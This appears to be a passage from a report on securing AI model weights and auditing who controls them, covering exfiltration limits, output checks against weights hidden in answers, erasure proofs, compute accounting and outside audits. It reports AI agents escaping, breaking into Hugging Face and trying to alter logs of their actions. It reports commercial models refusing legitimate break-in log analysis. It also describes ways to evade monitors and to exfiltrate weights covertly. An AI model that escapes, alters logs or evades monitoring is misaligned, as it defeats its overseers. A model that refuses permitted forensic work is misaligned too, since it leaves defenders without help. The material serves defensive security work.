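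The limit also restricts legitimate work. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, enough for about 31,000 tokens of plain text at 4 bytes each. Chatbot services commonly wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would reduce this to roughly 600 tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for instance by removing a model's reasoning from its answers.

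Transfers that exceed the limit have to be carried by hand on encrypted drives. That could rule out training one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft mentions exchanging drives once a day as a possibility but calls this speculative. It gives no figure for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and how long the laboratory needs to notice a theft. It tells laboratories to test regularly whether data can get out.

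### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A public chatbot can't work behind a 1-megabit limit, because it sends answers to millions of people. An intruder who controls one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for instance by writing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary user account would collect the answers and decode them.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their separate checking server for this threat. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should make nearly the same choices. The service logs the prompt, seed and answer, and the checking server repeats a random sample of these requests. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it one token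 at a time.

Rounding differences between machines sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so the checker has to accept either one. In the experiments, this happened at about 2 percent of positions. If an intruder could choose freely between two tokens at each of those positions, they could hide about one bit in every 50 tokens. Without the check, an intruder free to pick any of 131,072 tokens at every position could send 17 bits per token, or 850 bits in 50 tokens.

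Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted every token the checker would have accepted and calculated the most information any attack could hide in those choices, rather than simulating particular attacks. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

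The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper reports a rate below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its text. Over a million checks, the first could mean up to 10,000 false alarms, while the second would mean about 100, few enough that a security team might investigate them all.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. The checking server must be honest, the log must be complete and tamper-evident, and the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The intruder must have no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages. Specially designed prompts might produce more close choices than ordinary ones, a question Rinberg and colleagues leave for later work. The method detects a leak only after the answer has been sent, unless the service holds each answer until it passes the check.

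### Recording traffic without a shared machine

Rinberg and colleagues assume that one company runs both the service and the check. The problem is harder when a developer has to prove something to a rival government. The developer will fear that recording equipment supplied by the inspectors copies secrets, and the inspectors will fear that the developer's own equipment omits some traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway in which no single processor has to be trusted by both the developer and the inspectors. The gateway sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let each side watch what the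 other side's equipment sends. The developer can therefore confirm that the inspectors are receiving correct hashes and nothing else.

Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200). That chance depends on the fraction of records that are false, not on the total amount of traffic. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3 percent chance of finding one.

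The gateway also blocks some hidden messages that hashes can't rule out. Every network message contains some technical numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a dishonest sender could use them to encode information. The gateway replaces these with random numbers and evens out the timing of messages. The developer and the inspectors can use a coin-flip protocol to produce a random number that neither side controls. In a toy version, each side secretly picks a digit and publishes a hash of it, combined with a long random number so that nobody can guess the digit. Then both reveal their digits, add them and keep the last digit of the sum. If the developer picked 7 and the inspectors 5, the result is 2. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its digit before seeing the other's.

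The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. It would not detect a hidden radio or an undeclared cable, so someone would still have to inspect the building. It also would not check whether the answers themselves conceal anything, and Cankaya and colleagues point to work such as that of Rinberg and colleagues for that. A secret job could still run inside the cluster, though its results would be hard to get out, so accounting for all the computing done there is a separate task.

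### Sealed chips and erased memory

A third approach puts the boundary around each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which an AI chip and all its memory share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks a rule.

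The guarantee processor could encrypt weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only other approved enclosures could decrypt them. Stolen weights would then be useless on ordinary chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of all its secrets, including its signing key. An attacker with physical access would have to defeat the enclosure before reaching the kind of key that Chuang and colleagues extracted. Petrie and colleagues want the erasure mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, because otherwise someone might be able to trigger the erasure remotely and disable a whole data center.

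Control of a FlexHEG cluster would depend heavily on who sets the rules, which could be the owner of the chips or a group of governments that must agree on each change. The design could also require a firmware update every three months and stop any chip that misses one, so whoever writes the updates could block the chips' use by withholding one.

Nobody has built a working version, and Ansari notes that no published work has measured how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip. Ansari also argues against demanding an enclosure that nobody can open. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that reveal tampering, and the same standard may be more realistic for chips. An inspector could then learn that someone had opened an enclosure, but perhaps only after the weights had been taken.

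When a shared chip passes from one user to another, the first user's data may remain in memory. Nvidia's driver can overwrite memory that a program has released. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces how this works when the chip's confidential mode is on. The driver breaks a large area into smaller pieces and sends a cryptographically signed command to overwrite each one, so that other software on the server can't tamper with the commands. This protects the next user if the driver works properly, but it doesn't give an outsider any proof that the memory was overwritten.

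A proof of erasure shows that a device has erased its old memory contents. In a simple version, a verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for a hash of all that data combined with a fresh number. A device that had secretly kept its old contents wouldn't have room for all the random data, so it couldn't compute the hash. The tester must first disconnect the device so that no other machine can help it, and the verifier must know how much memory the device has.

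*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) made the first practical comparison of such methods. It found them feasible on cheap internet-connected devices, although slow devices needed several seconds, and no method was best in every setting. AI servers have much more memory. One with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, which would take about eight and a half minutes to fill over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. That delay would be acceptable between two teams' projects, but someone would first have to show that the method works on such hardware.

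### Handing a cluster to another team

Suppose Maya's team is taking over 100 servers from a team that has finished its project. Her team wants to be sure the previous users can't read its weights or interfere with its jobs. The order of the steps matters, because a previous user whose login still works could undo later steps.

1. Both teams list the servers, drives, network connections, management consoles and accounts, and agree on what must not cross the boundary. Nobody will test a connection that is missing from the list.
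2. The outgoing team saves the data it needs. Administrators then stop its jobs, end its sessions, close its accounts and withdraw the credentials of its service accounts. They wait until the longest-lasting access token has expired.
3. Technicians disconnect the cluster from outside networks, erase the memory, destroy the keys to the old data on the drives and switch the servers off and on again. If the hardware supports proof of erasure, they collect a proof from each server.
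4. Administrators reinstall approved firmware and software. Each server then answers a fresh attestation challenge, and the number of different servers that pass has to match the list. A technician also checks the seals and the door records, since a forged attestation would pass too.
5. Someone from neither team tries to get in with the outgoing team's old logins, tokens, badges and console passwords. The tester uses a valid login before and after, to confirm that the system was working when it refused the old ones.
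6. Technicians restore the approved connections. From inside the cluster, the tester tries to send out a worthless file by every route on the list, and faster than the outgoing limit allows. The transfer should fail or slow to the limit, an alarm should sound, and the attempt should appear in the log. The tester does this on all 100 servers, because testing ten would have only a 10 percent chance of finding a single faulty one.
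7. One person from each team signs the results, and the signed results go into the tamper-evident log. Only then does the key broker release the keys to Maya's weights.
8. The tester repeats the fifth and sixth steps after every change to the network, firmware or access rules, and also at times that nobody on the cluster can predict, since an insider who knew the schedule could close a forbidden connection for the test and reopen it afterwards.

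## Auditing the records to establish who held control

Developers can test isolation to find out whether a barrier works today, but they need records to find out who could get past it in earlier weeks. They would need to know this if a file matching checkpoint 310, the one Maya copied to cluster B, turned up on an outside server. An auditor should work out who could have taken the checkpoint before reading the access log. A careful thief won't appear in that log, and an auditor who reads it first will tend to suspect the people named in it.

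### Everyone who could have copied the checkpoint

The storage system's settings allow twelve researchers to read checkpoint 310. More people than that can gain access, because others can grant themselves the permission or take over an account that has it. For example, a help desk employee who can reset a researcher's login and register a new security key for the account can read whatever that researcher can.

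To find these people, the auditor lists every account that can read the file, then everyone who can take over one of those accounts or grant the same permission. The auditor does the same for the people just added, and repeats this until a round adds nobody new. In a made-up but ordinary company, the count might grow like this:

| Route to the checkpoint | People added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
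| May read the file | 12 researchers | 12 |
| Can add members to the researchers' group | 3 administrators | 15 |
| Can reset a researcher's login | 6 help desk employees | 21 |
| Can submit jobs as eval-runner, which may read the file | 28 other researchers | 49 |
| Can edit a code library that eval-runner's jobs load | 5 engineers | 54 |
| Control a machine that holds the decrypted weights | 4 administrators | 58 |
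| Can reset the help desk's own logins | 2 identity administrators | 60 |

Sixty people could have copied the file, five times as many as the settings suggest. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company has to supply another list.

Where the system requires approvals, the auditor also needs to know the smallest number of people who could have carried out an action. If copying model weights requires one requester and two of five approvers, that number appears to be three, but it is actually one if a single help desk employee can reset all three logins.

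The list also has to reflect the permissions in force at the time. The auditor can take an old snapshot of the settings and apply every logged change up to the hour in question. Continuing to the present also tests the log, because if the result differs from today's settings, someone changed a permission without leaving an entry. Dana could still escape this check by lowering the approval requirement at 02:00, restoring it at 03:00 and keeping both changes out of the log, since the two cancel out. Snapshots taken every ten minutes by a team she doesn't belong to would record the lower requirement at least five times.

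### Matching records that different people keep

The storage log shows that Maya's account copied the checkpoint between 14:12:05 and 14:38:45. The auditor tests that entry by looking for traces of the same event in logs that other people keep.

| Record | Who keeps it | What fits Maya's account | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Building security | Her badge entered at 08:50 | Her badge left at 13:20 |
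| Login | Identity team | She used her hardware key at 13:55 | Nobody logged in that day; an old session continued |
| Key use | Security team | One unlocking at 14:12 | Another unlocking at 14:40 |
| Network | Network team | 2 terabytes went to cluster B | Cluster B then sent 2 terabytes elsewhere |
| Power | Facilities staff | Cluster B's chips stayed idle until her job began | They ran at full power with no job in the scheduler |

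Some checks need only arithmetic. The entry gives the copy time as 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is right for 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second. An entry showing five minutes for the same file over the same connection would have to be false.

A mismatch usually has an innocent cause. Maya may have followed a colleague back in after lunch without scanning her badge, or started the copy from home. But each mismatch gives the auditor something specific to check. Google could have immediately caught someone else using Linwei Ding's badge by comparing the door record with his travel.

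Logs that agree are good evidence only to the extent that they are independent. If Dana administers the servers that store all five, she can make them agree, so together they are about as reliable as one log. The auditor should therefore work out who could have edited each log, as for the checkpoint, and give more weight to two logs with no possible editor in common than to five that share an administrator.

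### Events that should have left a record

An auditor can find missing entries by using one record to predict what another should contain. If 500 servers each load the model once a day, the security module should log 500 unlockings of the key each day. If it logged 503, someone unlocked the key three times with no matching load in the serving log. If it logged 497, three servers may have obtained the weights without going through the module.

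Logging software can write a short entry every minute to show that it was running during a quiet period. A 30-minute gap in these entries is long enough to copy a 2-terabyte file. An intruder may leave the regular entries alone and block only the incriminating ones, so a separate program should also make test reads at unpredictable times to check that reads are still being logged.

AI agents make this part of the audit more important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter the records of their actions. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehavior.

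### Accounting for every chip-hour

A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 × 720). If the logged jobs account for 6.5 million of them, and the auditor has verified from power readings that chips stood idle for another 0.5 million, then 0.2 million chip-hours, or 2.8 percent, remain unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the chips could have performed about 3 × 10^23 operations in the unexplained time, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

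Crashed jobs and restarts may explain the whole gap. An error of 1 percent in the logged job time would account for 65,000 chip-hours, a third of the gap. A gap's absolute size matters more than its percentage. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and insiders using 0.2 million chip-hours a month would need almost three years to reach that threshold. On a cluster of a million chips, the same 2.8 percent would let them reach it in under 11 days.

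*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which an outsider measures how much computing took place and checks that declared jobs explain nearly all of it. The paper notes that it is hard to tell how much work a chip did in an hour, because chips can run at below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their maximum speed. An operator can therefore hide work inside a declared job. If a training run needs 500,000 chip-hours and the operator logs it as a million, the operator can use the other 500,000 for something else and the totals will still match.

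Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. One is to verify how many operations each declared job needed and credit the operator only with the time an efficient run would have taken. This can make an honest operator look guilty. The logged jobs above performed about 9.4 × 10^24 operations. If the auditor believes an efficient operator would reach 5 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, those jobs account for only 5.2 million chip-hours, and the gap grows from 0.2 million to 1.5 million although nobody has hidden anything. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the calculation on a speed that operators achieve in practice, and helping a slow operator reach it.

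Another way is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power consumption. The estimate has to allow for the type of arithmetic, the temperature and the traffic to and from memory. It also has to allow for training software that repeats some calculations because that is faster than fetching the stored results. An operator could exaggerate the repetition, so the auditor has to cap the allowance for it. Small effects also add up. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. On this cluster, a variation of that size would amount to 72,000 to 144,000 chip-hours a month.

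Finally, an auditor can compare each job's pattern of power use with that of a verified job of the same kind. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might complete the declared job in fewer chip-hours and imitate the expected pattern. All of these methods depend on meters that the operator can't bypass with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator.

A company's own auditor has an easier task than a foreign inspector, because the auditor can read the code and rerun part of any job. If the company is worried about a few insiders, the auditor could probably expose a large secret training run by estimating realistically how long each job should take. Occasional private use of a finished model takes far less computing and would fall within the estimate's margin of error.

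### Samples and false alarms

An auditor who can't read every entry can read a random sample. If 1 percent of entries break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). If a log of a million entries contains only one violation, the same sample has a 0.03 percent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to read 950,000 entries to raise that chance to 95 percent. At five minutes per entry, the sample of 300 takes 25 hours and the larger one takes about 40 years of full-time work. Random sampling is therefore useful for detecting frequent violations, such as routinely approving requests that give no reason, but it is likely to miss a theft, which may appear as a single entry.

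Software can check every logged event, but it raises false alarms. Suppose a month's logs contain 10 million events, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It will raise about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. At 15 minutes per alarm, one analyst working full time would need more than a year to review them.

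Requiring a second detector to flag the same event would cut the false alarms to about 10 if the two detectors' errors were independent. They rarely are, because an unusual but legitimate event, such as moving a team's files to a new cluster, tends to trigger both.

Targeted review makes a larger share of alarms real. If only 20,000 of the 10 million events involve weights, decryption keys or approval rules, and all 10 malicious events are among them, the same detector raises about 20 false alarms and a third of its alarms are real. A person can read every record of the rarest events, including uses of the emergency account and changes to the list of approvers. A thief who knows which events are reviewed will try to avoid triggering them, so the auditor should also check a small random sample of the rest.

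### Planting thefts to test the alarms

Real thefts are too rare to test a claim that a detector catches 99 percent of them, so a company can plant harmless events that look like thefts, such as the unapproved copying of a worthless file named like a checkpoint. If its analysts catch 45 of 50, the detection rate for events of that kind is probably between 78 and 97 percent. Even if they catch all 20 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 86 percent.

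The analysts must not know which events are tests, so someone outside their team has to plant them. Before planting any, that person should give an outsider a hash of the full list of planned tests. Otherwise a thief who is caught can claim the theft was a test, and a friendly manager can add it to the list afterwards.

Planted events test only for the kinds of theft that the planner thought of, and more imaginative outside attackers tend to find more. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. That October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had also spent three weeks attacking it.

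### When a model refuses to read the logs

Security teams increasingly use AI models to analyze logs after a break-in. Hugging Face tried this in July 2026, after OpenAI's escaped agents had entered its systems, but the commercial models refused to analyze the logs. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the logs contained malicious commands and code for exploiting security flaws, which the models' safeguards are meant to block. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model whose weights anyone can download and run.

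The models were capable of the work, but their providers couldn't tell a company investigating a break-in from the attacker. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for sharing private data, proposes that the investigator attach proof of where the logs came from and why it needs them analyzed, so that the provider can make a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own technology, and an intruder who had taken over the security team's accounts might be able to present the same proof. Still, the problem is real, and companies should know about it before they have to investigate a break-in.

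An auditor can prepare by testing the chosen model on old attack logs and keeping a downloadable model as a backup. Running the backup on the company's own machines also avoids sending the logs to another company. Whichever model the auditor uses, a person should check its findings against the original entries, because an attacker can insert instructions into a log for the model to ignore later entries.

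### Auditors who work for the people they audit

The chief executive may not be one of the sixty people who could have copied checkpoint 310, but could order any of them to do it. Executives can also exempt a project from logging, or cut the budget of an auditor who asks about the exemption. The auditor should therefore list every exception to the rules and find out both who requested it and who entered it into the system.

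Several kinds of auditor could do this, and each has a different weakness:

| Auditor | Who appoints it | What it can see | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, ideally its board | Potentially everything, without secrets leaving the company | It examines its own employer |
| Outside assessor | Usually the company | What the company agrees to show | The company can limit what it sees and publishes |
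| Regulator | The government | What the law lets it demand | Cost, and the government's own interests |
| Another state | The parties to an agreement | Declared jobs, meters and inspected sites | Inspectors might steal secrets |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes internal audit as a team inside the company that reports directly to the board. The chief audit executive proposes the audit plan, and the board approves it. This gives the auditors some protection from the chief executive, unless the chief executive also controls the board. Gomez and colleagues note that it is hard to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A board that wants to keep executives in check should reserve for itself the power to hire, pay and dismiss the chief audit executive, and include the executives' own accounts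 in the audit.

A company can staff the audit with employees, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees can read sensitive logs without the logs leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence, and an engineer who moves into the audit team may have to check controls they built. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets and may be reluctant to criticize a client that also buys its consulting. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists. This would let employees handle the raw access logs while an outsider chooses the random sample and plants the test events.

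An audit that checks only the paperwork can miss failures in practice. Equifax, a US credit bureau, had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017, but it left known flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who reads a policy on resetting logins should also try to reset one.

Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. That is reasonable for a board's procedures, but an annual audit would discover a half-hour theft six months after it happened, on average. Gomez and colleagues describe faster options, including special reviews that take six to eight weeks and continuous automated checks. Continuous checks cost more to set up, but software can compare records of checkpoint reads and approval-rule changes every few minutes.

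### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is a good test of what an outside assessor can learn and tell the public, although it didn't cover who controlled the weights.

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

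METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

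Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That reason is plausible, but readers can't distinguish it from an excuse by a company with something to hide. METR accepted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

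METR's record gives some reason to rely on it. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also criticized Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample. In November, METR found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration in AI development.

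Publishing a full audit of access records could help a thief, because it would list everyone who can reach the weights. If the public version leaves out that evidence, a second assessor could read the full version and report whether the missing evidence supports the findings. thezvi wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic.

METR has stronger rights under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and it can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The article also reports that assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish. Even METR can't see customer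 data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The ban on customer data protects customers, but it could also prevent METR from discovering insiders who were using a model through what looked like a customer's account.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, since bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a full audit of the company, but six people could still thoroughly check a narrow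 set of records, such as every export of weights.

Bank examiners also differ from METR in that the bank doesn't choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own assessors and could decline to renew an arrangement with one that embarrassed them. Thieves could also use an assessor's access to reach a developer's systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

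### Regulators

A regulator can demand records that a company would rather not show an assessor. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches how similar systems could work for AI.

The strictest option would need a new law. Developers of high-risk models would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports, and government teams would inspect their sites and try to break in. The regulator could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the best protection against foreign governments and to cost the industry the most. A milder option would require an outside security audit only of companies that sell AI to the federal government. The industry could also certify its own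 members, but the standards might be weak because companies would be free to stay out. With no formal system, each company would decide how much security to have.

Break-in attempts by a government team would be especially useful for establishing who holds control, because they test indirect routes that a company may have left off its own list. But the inspectors would learn those routes too. A company in court against one part of the government, as in the dispute over Claude, may doubt that another part will keep what it learns to itself. A law could reduce that concern by limiting what inspectors may copy and who may read their reports.

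### Verification between states

Rival governments can't rely on a shared regulator or court. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit large training runs. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. Each data center would record what its chips did, and the inspectors would check that any unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden run.

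The arithmetic is the same as for a single cluster, but a government has more ways to cheat. It could spread a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. It could also leave some chips off the list. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

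Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A cheat will choose the check that is easiest to evade, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. For example, excellent accounting in declared data centers is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

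The main objection is that a log detailed enough to prove what a model was trained on could help a rival copy the model. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing the data on a small cluster that both sides have secured and that would release little more than a verdict. They also borrow from nuclear inspections, where inspectors read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could take apart a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

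The cost depends on how precise the evidence has to be. A few standard meters can measure a whole building, but measuring each chip separately may mean redesigning the servers and fitting thousands of sensors. Some existing chips may be too insecure for methods that rely on their built-in features, and their owners would have to replace them.

Whistleblower programs need no new hardware. An employer under orders to cheat would watch its staff closely, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it regularly send all the relevant employees to an office run by the inspectors, for visits of equal length, so that it can't tell who reported something. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent. If only 10 know, the chance is 18 percent. A government can therefore defeat the program by keeping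 a project small and picking loyal staff, and it could keep the project even smaller by giving more of the work to AI agents.

Most of the technical methods aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues still expected that states could get around the chip features and sensors until the technology improved substantially. Inspections and interviews could start much sooner if governments agreed to them.

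Inspectors would also need an agreed response to results like the missing 0.2 million chip-hours, which might be a secret training run or a month of badly logged crashes. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring and, if doubts remain, a temporary shutdown of the cluster. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action, because a single inspector who could shut down a rival's computers would have a great deal of control over them.
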